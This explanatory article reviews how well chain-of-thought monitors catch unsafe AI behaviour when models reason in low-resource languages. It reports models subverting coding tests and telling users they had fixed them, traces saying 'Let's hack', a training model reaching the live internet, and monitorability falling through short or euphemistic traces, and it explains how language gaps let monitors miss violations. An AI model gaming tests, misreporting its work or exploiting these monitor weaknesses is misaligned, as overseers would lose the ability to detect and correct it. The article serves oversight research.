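# Chain-of-thought monitoring in low-resource languages

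## What a chain-of-thought monitor does and what counts as a low-resource language

Chain-of-thought monitoring means supervising an AI model by reading the text it writes while working towards an answer. Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they reply to a user or take an action. A monitor is a second system, often another language model, that reads the trace, the response or both and flags signs of unsafe behaviour. Monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

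Researchers have studied reasoning traces mostly in English, but people also use language models in Swahili, Yoruba and other low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A difference between the languages used in testing and those used in practice is called a linguistic distribution shift. A monitor that catches unsafe behaviour in English may not catch it as often in other languages, because a change of language could disrupt any of the several steps between the model's reasoning and the monitor's decision.

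### From a trace to a flag

A coding task with no honest solution makes a convenient example. If the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have subverted the tests. At OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, gave models tasks of this kind. In one trace the model wrote "we can attempt to trick" and then conceded that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". (Monkey patching means replacing part of a program while it runs.)

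A monitor gives a trace like this a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold the developer has set. With a threshold of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, for example, it would flag a trace that scores 85. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, write that the developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or look at it more closely. Guan and colleagues also show a less helpful trace from the same kind of task. There the model cheated on the tests but wrote nothing suspicious and told the user that it had made the fix, so a monitor that reads only that trace has no reason to give it a high score.

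Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and does not cheat in another 1,000. If the monitor flags 90 of the cheating runs, its detection rate is 90%. If it also flags 50 of the honest runs, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run tends to raise both rates. A detection rate therefore means little on its own, since a monitor that flags every run has a detection rate of 100%.

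Guan and colleagues multiply the detection rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged, and call the result g-mean². In the example, this gives 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, while a monitor that tosses a coin gets 0.25. They prefer g-mean² to measures such as accuracy because those change with how common the misbehaviour is. This also matters when comparing languages, since a model may misbehave more often in one than in another. The base rate still matters to whoever handles the flags. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor with 99% detection and 1% false alarms raises about ten false flags for every true one. Whether that is tolerable depends on how burdensome each flag is. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the model can easily be made to try again.

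### Why developers read the trace

One reason to read traces is how these models compute. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the Transformer, which passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A computation with enough sequential steps must therefore use the trace as working memory. If the most dangerous behaviour needs long reasoning, some of that reasoning has to appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues add the empirical claim that models learn from their training text to use the trace much as people use language, so people can understand it by default.

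Models also write out plans when they don't need to. Their traces have included phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a weaker reason to rely on monitoring, because a model could lose it or learn to override it, and they recommend monitoring only in addition to other safety methods.

The limit on computation holds in any language, but the readability of the trace depends on training text, of which Yoruba has very little.

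Guan and colleagues tested monitors that saw only the trace, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Monitors that saw only the trace did clearly better than those that saw only the actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Developers have acted on this finding. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent Codex, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, run first. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript. In September 2026, this system flagged within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the live internet. The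 detection is credited to the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the trace contributed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, reported that the model's monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can detect what the model is doing, had decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its own trace and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI cautioned that these findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and said it had seen no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It described Astra as its most capable broad release and said it had extended monitoring to all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers.

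That caveat applies to only part of the decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer technical document, also reports tests in which nobody pushed the model to hide anything, and the monitor did worse there too when it read only the trace. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter traces, some empty or nearly empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also showed much more control over its traces than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers gave instructions about the form of the trace, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

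Later reports also suggest that monitorability is declining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found Astra could solve, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes. This matters for the argument from working memory, because a model that can solve harder problems without written reasoning has less need to write. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected. If monitorability is declining in general, any further loss of it in Swahili or Yoruba matters more.

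### Five conditions for a working monitor

A chain-of-thought monitor flags the right cases only if five conditions hold: a readable trace exists, the answer depends on it, the trace includes what matters, the response follows from it, and the monitor scores it correctly. The language could make any one of these conditions fail without affecting the others.

In some languages, a model may not produce a readable trace for a monitor to check. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The models produced a valid trace and answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba. These results don't separate trace failures from answer failures, and the models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), so the results should not be used to estimate how a system like Astra would perform.

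The answer must also depend on the trace, a property called reliance here. A model can reach its answer another way and still write a sensible explanation that has no effect on the answer. Researchers check for this by altering or cutting the trace to see whether the answer changes. Language could increase or decrease reliance. For example, a model may recall a fact easily in English but need to work it out in Swahili, in which case the Swahili trace would be more informative.

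Disclosure means that the trace includes what influenced the answer. Researchers often test it by planting a hint and checking whether the trace mentions it. Resck and colleagues stress that a trace can drive the answer and still omit the decisive influence. A trace can also be readable without being complete, which is why *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures for legibility and coverage. Language can limit what a trace includes, because the same content takes more tokens in lower-resource languages. A model with a fixed token allowance therefore has room for fewer steps in Yoruba than in English and has to leave some out.

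A model's response may not follow from its trace. A model might write in its trace that a request looks like an attempt to make a poison, then supply the recipe anyway. A monitor that reads only the trace could take that warning as a sign that the model will refuse. The risk may grow when the trace and the response are in different languages, because a model that has learned to refuse in English may not refuse as reliably in Yoruba.

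Even a complete and honest trace is useless to a monitor that cannot read it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful trace in French and a monitor that does not understand French. The model is unmonitorable for that monitor, although the trace contains all the necessary information. Monitorability is therefore a property of a model and a monitor together, and a better monitor can improve it with no change to the model.

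A monitor is more likely to understand a language partly than not at all, and partial understanding is harder to spot. Small differences in wording can matter even when the monitor knows the language. On the coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. Astra's result was worse at short trace lengths, which OpenAI attributes mostly to where the monitor's cutoff fell and partly to Astra's mild euphemisms. A monitor that understands Swahili poorly could make the same mistake with much plainer wording. If it scored the trace in the earlier example 65 instead of 85, the trace would fall below the threshold of 70 and go unflagged.

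More text does not always help the monitor either. In one AISI simulation, a monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions and 51% when it also read the full trace, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop, and other tests have found that traces help, so the result may not hold in other settings. A plausible explanation in the trace may have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged.

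### Four languages in one exchange

"The language" of a test is ambiguous because the prompt, the reasoning trace, the response and the monitor's instructions can each be in a different language, and a researcher can vary any of them. For example, a user might write in Swahili to a model that reasons in English and replies in Swahili, while a monitor with English instructions checks the exchange.

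Studies that mix up these four can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a team translates its prompts into Swahili and finds that detection hardly drops. If the model still reasoned in English, the monitor was reading English, and the result is little evidence of how well it reads Swahili. Another team might translate English traces into Swahili before giving them to the monitor. That isolates the monitor's reading ability, but it doesn't show what the model would have written if it had reasoned in Swahili. The monitor's instructions are the easiest of the four to forget. A monitor may have to apply an English definition of "deception" to a Yoruba sentence, and a bad score could come from the definition, the sentence or the combination.

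### Measuring resource level

Resource level is the amount of text available in a language, so a language with tens of millions of speakers, such as Yoruba, can still be low-resource. Resck and colleagues estimate it from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text in 167 languages, by taking the base-10 logarithm of each language's token count. Each whole step on this scale is therefore a tenfold difference in tokens. English scores 12.45, Swahili 7.49 and Yoruba 4.63.

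The logarithms make the gaps look smaller than they are. The collection has about 2.8 trillion (10^12.45) tokens of English and about 43,000 (10^4.63) of Yoruba, which is less text than a short novel. That is about 66 million English tokens for every Yoruba token. Even Swahili, with more than 700 times as much text as Yoruba, has only about one token for every 90,000 in English.

This scale has no cutoff that separates low-resource languages from the rest, and the eight languages in the study are spread unevenly along it. English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Bengali all lie within 2.5 steps of one another, with Bengali lowest at 9.98. Swahili is far below Bengali, and Yoruba is far below Swahili, so any trend that extends to the bottom of the scale depends heavily on those two languages.

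The token counts are also only a proxy for a model's training data. The developers of the four models have not disclosed that data, which may include curated, translated or synthetic text that a web collection would miss. A model could hardly learn to reason in Yoruba from the 43,000 tokens in CulturaX, but the four models produced a valid trace and answer for about a third of the Yoruba questions, so their training data probably contained more Yoruba.

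Resource level is also correlated with other features of a language, such as its family, its script and the way a model splits its words into tokens. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that eight languages are too few to separate the effects of these features. If a monitor does worse in Yoruba than in English, scarcity of text is one of several possible explanations.

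## Which language a model reasons in, and how good the reasoning is

A model asked a question in Swahili often writes its reasoning trace in English. The language of the trace affects both how good the reasoning is and how easily a monitor can read it.

### Why models default to English

Training explains much of models' tendency to reason in English or Chinese. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which developers usually teach a model to write long traces. Developers first fine-tune the model on questions paired with example traces, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Good example traces are rare outside English and Chinese, so the first stage mostly teaches the model to reason in those two languages. The second stage may strengthen this tendency. If English traces lead to correct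 answers more often, rewarding correct answers favours English, whatever language the user writes in.

Training that improves a model's reasoning in English can also weaken its reasoning in other languages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the open model Qwen2.5-7B with further training on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same 20,000 English traces and gave them maths problems in several languages. On French problems, the original model scored 89.6% when reasoning in English and the maths version scored 90.6%. When they reasoned in French, the original scored 67.2% and the maths version 21.2%. With Chinese reasoning, the maths version scored 39.8%, compared with 76.2% for the original, even though the extra training text included Chinese.

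### Measuring and controlling the language of a trace

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reason in the language of the prompt. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six were Qwen or Llama models trained to imitate the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, a larger Chinese model, and their names here begin with "R1". The other two were Qwen3 models. The main tests were MMMLU, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions in 15 languages, and MGSM, which has 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages.

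The researchers measured language compliance, the share of the reasoning trace that is in the language of the prompt. They split each trace into sentences and used a program called GlotLID to identify each sentence's language. If the prompt is in Swahili and eight of ten equally long sentences in the trace are too, compliance is 80%.

Compliance scores depend on whether language is identified by sentence or by token. The study's preprint, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), also reports compliance by token, and on that measure even the traces for English questions score only about 46% English, compared with about 96% by sentence. A single word, name or number often contains too little information for the program to identify its language. Since English scores about 96% by sentence, a Swahili score of 96% means that practically the whole trace is in Swahili. Middle scores are harder to interpret,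 because a compliance of 40% could mean that two in five traces are entirely in Swahili or that every trace switches language partway through.

Zhao and colleagues tried to control the reasoning language in two ways. The first was an instruction in the prompt, such as a German sentence asking the model always to think in German. The second was to start the trace with a short prefix in the target language, roughly "By request, I will begin to think in German", and let the model continue from there. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, and text that opens in German usually continues in German.

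### The accuracy cost of the prefix

The plain instruction often failed, and the prefix usually worked but often made the answers worse. These are some of the MMMLU results from Zhao and colleagues:

| Model and language | Compliance, instruction | Compliance, prefix | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Swahili | 2% | 96% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, German | 1% | 89% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
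| R1-Llama-70B, Yoruba | 9% | 94% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| R1-Llama-70B, Swahili | 6% | 90% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| R1-Llama-70B, Bengali | 1% | 91% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, Swahili | 7% | 76% | 0.21 | 0.04 |

(The paper's list of models has an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 where its results tables have one with 14 billion.)

Qwen3-14B followed the instruction almost as rarely in German as in Swahili, so scarcity of text can't be the only reason that models reason in English. Scarcity seems to matter more for accuracy once the prefix takes effect. Qwen3-14B lost 10 points in German and 24 in Swahili.

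The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. With the prefix, Qwen3-14B did no better than chance in Swahili. R1-Qwen-7B scored 0.04, probably because many of its runs ended without a usable answer. Bad reasoning alone would not normally produce a score so far below chance.

The cost is not universal, however. R1-Llama-70B lost only 4 points in Yoruba and almost nothing in Swahili, and in Bengali it improved by 11 points. It was the largest model in the study, but size isn't a complete explanation, because the same prefix hurt Qwen3-14B much more than the smaller R1-Qwen-7B in absolute terms. (R1-Qwen-7B had less accuracy to lose.)

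The prefix lowers accuracy more on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues also used 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. With the plain instruction, R1-Qwen-32B solved 25% of them in Swahili and 30% in Telugu, an Indian language that both research teams treat as low-resource. With the prefix, it solved none in either language, while its score in Chinese fell only from 42% to 40%. On the multiple-choice questions, the prefix had lowered the same model's Swahili score by just 3 points, so an easy test can miss most of the loss in accuracy.

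Language family may explain some of the differences between languages, but most of its apparent effect in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues came from Swahili and Yoruba, the two languages with the least text. For each pair of languages, Zhao and colleagues took the questions a model answered correctly in at least one language and measured the share it answered correctly in both. Pairs of Indo-European languages, such as English and German, averaged 0.538, and pairs with only one Indo-European language averaged 0.489. Without Swahili and Yoruba, the averages were 0.565 and 0.551.

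### Misreading the question and reasoning badly

A model may answer a Swahili question wrongly because it misunderstands the question or because it reasons badly in Swahili. Barua and colleagues separated these two causes by comparing three conditions. In the first, both the question and the reasoning are in English. In the second, the question is in Swahili but the model reasons in English, so any loss of accuracy comes mainly from misunderstanding the question. In the third, both are in Swahili, and any further loss comes from the language of the reasoning.

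They fine-tuned four base models on the same 20,000 English traces. These are the percentages of problems solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems:

| Base model | English question, English trace | Swahili question, English trace | Swahili question, Swahili trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2 | 45.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6 | 71.4 | 21.2 |
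| Gemma3-12B | 76.6 | 67.0 | 40.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost about 40 points when the question was in Swahili, and nearly all of its remaining points when it also reasoned in Swahili. Gemma3-12B, which Google trained on more than 140 languages, was the weakest of the four models in English and the strongest in Swahili. A model's score in English is therefore a poor predictor of how well it reasons in a low-resource language.

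Increasing model size alone did not make models reason as well in other languages as in English. Barua and colleagues tested R1-Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME problems. When reasoning in English, the larger models understood questions in most languages well enough to come close to their English scores, but they remained well behind in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. When the models reasoned in the language of the question, accuracy in those three languages stayed near zero at every size. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning in the question's language instead of English reduced accuracy by 28.8% on average across the nine languages. The 32-billion-parameter model reasoning in any of those languages did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model working entirely in English.

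Earlier work on short traces found that most of the gap came from understanding the question. Barua and colleagues attribute their different result to the length of their traces, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. This is a problem for monitoring, because the tasks that most need it are likely to involve long reasoning.

More training data in the target language improves reasoning. The same team translated 1,000 English traces into each language with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. When reasoning in Telugu, the resulting model solved 15.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 3.3% after fine-tuning on 20,000 English traces. The English-trained version still did far better in English, solving 42.3%, but the improvement in Telugu suggests that much of the weakness comes from a lack of examples rather than from the language itself.

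Both studies used open models from 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters. Given how much the newer and more multilingual base models improved, a frontier model from late 2026 probably reasons much better in Swahili than these did. The scores above can't be used to estimate how much better.

### Swapping traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues also tested the quality of the traces more directly by swapping them between languages. They had models solve the MGSM problems in all 11 languages, using the prefix to keep each trace in the language of its question. They then gave a model a question in one language and the trace for the same problem in another, and asked for the final answer without further reasoning. If the traces were equally good, swapping them would make little difference.

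The language of the reasoning traces greatly affected accuracy. R1-Qwen-14B scored 0.87 on Chinese questions with its own Chinese traces and 0.40 with Telugu ones. On Telugu questions, its accuracy rose from 0.38 with Telugu traces to 0.87 with Chinese ones. R1-Qwen-32B was less affected, but its accuracy on Chinese questions fell from 0.90 to 0.58 with Telugu traces.

The language of the question made much less difference. With Chinese traces, R1-Qwen-14B scored between 0.83 and 0.88 in nine of the 11 languages, and 0.74 in German and French. A finished trace for a maths problem normally contains the result, so the model may only have had to find the number and copy it. Similar scores therefore don't show that it understood the questions equally well. The experiment tests whether a trace leads to the right answer, and gives little evidence of whether the model could have worked out that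 answer from the question alone.

Telugu traces may do so badly because the reasoning in them is wrong, or because the model has trouble using sound reasoning when it is written in Telugu. To test which, Zhao and colleagues translated all the traces into English with Google Translate and repeated the swaps. If the reasoning were sound, translation should have raised the scores, but R1-Qwen-14B's score on Chinese questions with Telugu traces fell from 0.40 to 0.37. Scores with Swahili traces rose slightly after translation (from 0.33 to 0.35 on English questions, for example).

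Zhao and colleagues conclude that models make better use of English traces even when the meaning is the same, and they cite Swahili and Telugu as examples. Their figures support this only weakly. The Telugu scores went down, and the gain for Swahili on English questions is about five of the 250 problems. The results fit better with the simpler explanation that most of these traces contained bad reasoning. Poor machine translation could also have hidden some benefit.

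In another version of the experiment, the researchers swapped traces that the models had written under the plain instruction, without the prefix. Only 2% of the text in R1-Qwen-14B's traces for Telugu questions was in Telugu, according to the preprint by Zhao and colleagues. Models that ignore the instruction mostly write in English. Yet these traces were no better than the ones in Telugu, and the score on Chinese questions was 0.36 with them. If bad Telugu writing had been the main problem, traces with almost no Telugu should have done much better, so the model had probably misunderstood many of the questions before it began to reason.

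### How reasoning breaks down in low-resource languages

What a failed trace looks like matters for monitoring, but accuracy scores don't show it. Barua and colleagues collected R1-Llama-70B's wrong answers on AIME problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them into five types of error. Native speakers then checked the sorting.

When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of its errors were faulty reasoning steps and only 0.7% were failures to generate proper text. When it reasoned in the language of the question, generation failures rose to 11.3% of errors. In low-resource languages, these included repeating the same words endlessly without ever getting to the problem. Conceptual errors, in which the model misunderstands or misapplies an idea, rose slightly overall, from 21.4% to 24.9%. In Telugu they doubled, from 14% of errors with English reasoning to 28% with Telugu reasoning.

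These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so they understate the change if the model also makes more mistakes. For example, if it got 30 of 100 problems wrong when reasoning in English and 60 wrong when reasoning in Telugu, conceptual errors would rise from about 4 to about 17, a fourfold increase, while their share would only double. For the same reason, the number of faulty reasoning steps can grow even when their share falls, as it did across all the languages, from 47.6% to 34.4%.

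Some problems don't depend on the language of the trace. For Latvian, about 34% of errors came from misunderstanding the question, whether the model reasoned in English or Latvian.

### What this means for a monitor

The default to English helps with monitoring because an English trace is easier to read for a monitor that works best in English. The reasoning is also usually better. A developer who forces the model to reason in Swahili gives up both advantages, but Swahili-speaking users and reviewers can then check the reasoning themselves, which is the reason Zhao and colleagues gave for wanting the two languages to match.

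A clear English trace can rest on a misreading of the prompt. Suppose a user asks a coding agent in Telugu to delete the temporary files, and the model misreads this as a request to delete all the files. Its trace might be a well-organised English plan for doing so. A monitor that reads only the trace would conclude that the agent was following instructions. To catch the mistake, the monitor would also have to read the Telugu prompt and interpret it more accurately than the model did.

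Forcing a model to reason in the native language causes different problems. A simple program can detect endless repetition without translating the Telugu, and the developer can then stop the run and try again. Conceptual errors are harder to deal with. When a capable model makes an elementary mistake in English, there is some reason to suspect sabotage, but the same mistake in Telugu may just reflect weak reasoning. A monitor will therefore raise more false alarms if it flags these mistakes and miss more sabotage if it ignores them.

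Weak reasoning may also limit the harm a model can do. If a dangerous plan needs many correct steps and a model cannot complete them in Telugu, it cannot carry out the plan while reasoning in that language. This gives little protection in practice, because a model without a prefix can reason in English.

Neither study included a monitor or any unsafe behaviour, so it is unknown how often these problems would occur. A model can fail to solve a maths problem and still reveal an intention to cheat in its trace, since writing "I will change the test" takes much less skill than solving an AIME problem. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't imply an equal drop in the detection rate.

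Developers also can't assume that a model will keep to one language. In a preprint, Zhao and colleagues report that R1-Llama-70B, when simply told to think in Swahili, wrote 6% of its reasoning in Swahili on multiple-choice questions and 90% on grade-school maths problems. A developer who tested only the multiple-choice questions would conclude that the monitor needs to read only English, then deploy it on maths traces written mostly in Swahili.

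## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Researchers measure how much a model relies on its reasoning trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. More change indicates greater reliance.

The few multilingual tests of this kind suggest that models rely on their traces more often in low-resource languages, at least when answering factual questions. Greater reliance would help monitoring, but the evidence is thin, and monitoring also requires other conditions.

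### Four ways to alter a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of English multiple-choice questions. They altered the model's written reasoning in four ways, and later multilingual studies adapted their methods.

The simplest test is to cut the trace short and ask for the answer. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all five, the last four probably had no influence on the answer. Another test is to insert a mistake and let the model continue from there. One question came down to finding 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, so it was evidently following its trace.

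The researchers also replaced whole traces with dots to check whether the model merely benefits from having more tokens to compute with. The dots did not improve accuracy. Finally, they had a language model paraphrase the traces. If an answer depends on the exact wording, the trace might contain information that a human reader would miss. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording probably mattered little.

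Reliance varied widely between tasks. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its trace when it can't do the task without one. Their model solved 28% of the algebra problems without a trace and 43% with one, but it got 96% of the easiest science questions right either way. Smaller models also relied on their traces more. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

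If this explanation is right, how much a model needs its written reasoning should also depend on the language. For example, a model that knows a fact in English but not in Yoruba would need its written reasoning more when answering in Yoruba.

None of these tests can prove that a trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer, because the researchers had no independent record of that process. If altering a trace changes the answer, this shows only that the model did not ignore the trace.

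### Measuring the change

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. With an open model, researchers can also read off the probability that the model gives to each answer. Let z be the probability of its original answer given the original trace, and z′ the probability of that same answer given the altered trace. Resck and colleagues use three measures:

- Δp = z − z′, the fall in probability
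- Δlog p = log z − log z′, the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability
- the answer flip, which is 1 if the model now prefers another option and 0 otherwise

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.99, which falls to 0.30 when a researcher inserts a mistake into the reasoning. Then Δp is 0.69 and Δlog p is log(0.99/0.30), or about 1.19. The answer flips only if another option now has a higher probability. It would flip if one had 0.60, but not if the other three had 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20.

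Δlog p measures the proportional fall, which makes comparisons between languages fairer. Models tend to be less certain in low-resource languages, and an answer whose probability starts at 0.66 can't fall by 0.69. If it falls to 0.20, it shrinks by the same factor as in the first example, so Δlog p is again 1.19, although Δp is only 0.46. However, a few extreme falls can dominate an average of Δlog p. A fall from 0.99 to 0.001 gives 6.9, nearly six times as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.30, though the model may have switched to another option in both cases.

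### Wrong numbers in maths traces

Zhao and colleagues altered traces for the grade-school maths problems in 11 languages. The models had written these traces with the prefix that steers them towards the language of the question. In one test, the researchers removed the first, middle or last third of the trace. In another, they changed a number in the last sentence and counted how often the model gave that wrong number as its answer. These are some of the results:

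| Model | English | German | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 33% | 38% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 28% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

R1-Qwen-32B followed the wrong number five times as often in Swahili as in English. However, it did so almost as often in Chinese as in Swahili, even though Chinese has far more text, so English is the exception. R1-Llama-70B's results match the languages' resource levels more closely. The two smallest models in the table show no such gap, and R1-Llama-8B followed the wrong number less often in Swahili than in English.

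A model could have a low percentage even if its answers depend on the trace. The earlier steps still lead to the right number, so a model that uses the whole trace could detect the conflict and discard the wrong number. R1-Qwen-32B may therefore have used its English traces more thoroughly than its Swahili ones.

For the Qwen3 models, the answer depends heavily on the test. Qwen3-32B lost 86% of its accuracy in English and 89% in Swahili when the researchers removed the last third of its traces, but it almost never copied the wrong number, which might suggest that it didn't need them. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had seen the problems during training. That would explain why Qwen3-32B rarely copied the wrong number, but not why its accuracy fell, since a model that had memorised the answers should still have been able to give them with shortened traces.

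Changes in accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on its written reasoning when its accuracy is already low. The wrong numbers lowered R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy by 74 percentage points in English but only 3 in Swahili. It had initially solved just 5% of the Swahili problems, so its accuracy could fall by at most 5 points. It copied nearly the same share of the wrong numbers in both languages.

Altering the trace sometimes improved accuracy in Telugu. R1-Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 32 points when the researchers removed the first third of its traces, which fits with the poor quality of many Telugu traces. The traces clearly affected the model's answers, but a measure based on lost accuracy gives a negative score when accuracy rises.

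Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on the end of the trace and more on the earlier parts. Their English results for the R1-Qwen models support the first half of this claim. Without the last third of the trace, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 51% of its accuracy and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 27%. Greater dependence on the earlier parts is harder to see in these results, because removing the first third lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points and the larger model's by only 2.

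### Facts and reasoning in eight languages

Resck and colleagues directly tested whether models' reliance on their written reasoning changes with a language's resource level. They gave four models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B) the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The questions cover eight subjects. Four, including world religions and clinical knowledge, mainly test factual knowledge, and the other four, including formal logic and school mathematics, mainly test reasoning.

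The study's main safeguard is its comparison of the two kinds of question. Yoruba differs from English in many ways besides the amount of available text, but a difference that made every Yoruba trace easier to disrupt should affect both kinds of question.

The team cut each trace to its first third, replaced every character with a dot, swapped one word for its antonym, or paraphrased the first three-quarters and let the model finish. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, produced the antonyms and paraphrases. Swapping one word leaves the rest of the trace in place, including any sentence that already states the answer, so the model may still have used the trace even if its answer doesn't change.

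For each combination of model, subject and language, the researchers averaged Δlog p. They then fitted this equation to the averages:

average Δlog p = model effect + subject effect + β × resource level

The first two terms allow for some models and subjects having higher reliance in every language. The slope β is the change in reliance for each tenfold increase in tokens, so a negative slope means that reliance rises as text becomes scarcer. The researchers estimated separate slopes for knowledge and reasoning questions:

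| Change to the trace | Knowledge slope | Reasoning slope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replaced with dots | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| One word swapped for its antonym | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrased | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

English and Yoruba are 7.8 steps apart on the scale. With inserted mistakes, a slope of −0.16 therefore predicts an average Δlog p about 1.3 higher in Yoruba than in English on knowledge questions. The actual difference was 1.2. On reasoning questions, there was almost no difference between the two languages.

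The study has thousands of answers but only eight resource levels, and an ordinary significance test might not account for that. The researchers therefore assigned the eight levels to the eight languages in all 40,320 possible ways and calculated the slope for each. The p-value is the share of assignments with a slope at least as extreme as the observed one. By this test, the knowledge slope was significant for every change except cutting the trace, and the difference between the two slopes was significant for three of the four changes.

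Cutting the trace gave the opposite result for reasoning questions, where answers depended less on the trace in languages with less available text. One possible reason is that a bad maths trace in Yoruba rarely helps the model reach the right answer, so removing two-thirds of it makes little difference. Resck and colleagues found that trace length didn't explain the result.

The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions also appears in individual answers. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both English and Yoruba, a swapped word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. The gap was much smaller on reasoning questions, where only the Yoruba answer changed 73 times and only the English answer 40 times.

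The maths results from Zhao and colleagues, in which the larger R1 models followed wrong numbers more often in Swahili, conflict with this less than they first appear to. A wrong final number is much more likely to sway the answer than a wrong word in the middle of the reasoning. Their clearest gap was also between English and every other language, including Chinese, so it is weak evidence about the effect of having little text in a language.

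### The Reliance Hypothesis

Resck and colleagues explain their results with the Reliance Hypothesis: models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. Suppose a model is asked which religion celebrates a certain festival. In English, it can recall the answer, so a wrong word in its trace makes no difference. In Yoruba, it may have to piece the answer together as it writes, so a wrong word can lead to a wrong answer. It has to work out a maths problem in any language, so recalling fewer facts in Yoruba has little effect on how much it relies on its reasoning there.

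The trend was steepest in world religions. Accuracy fell from about 80% in English to 30% in Yoruba, while the share of answers that changed when a word was swapped rose from 2% to about 10%.

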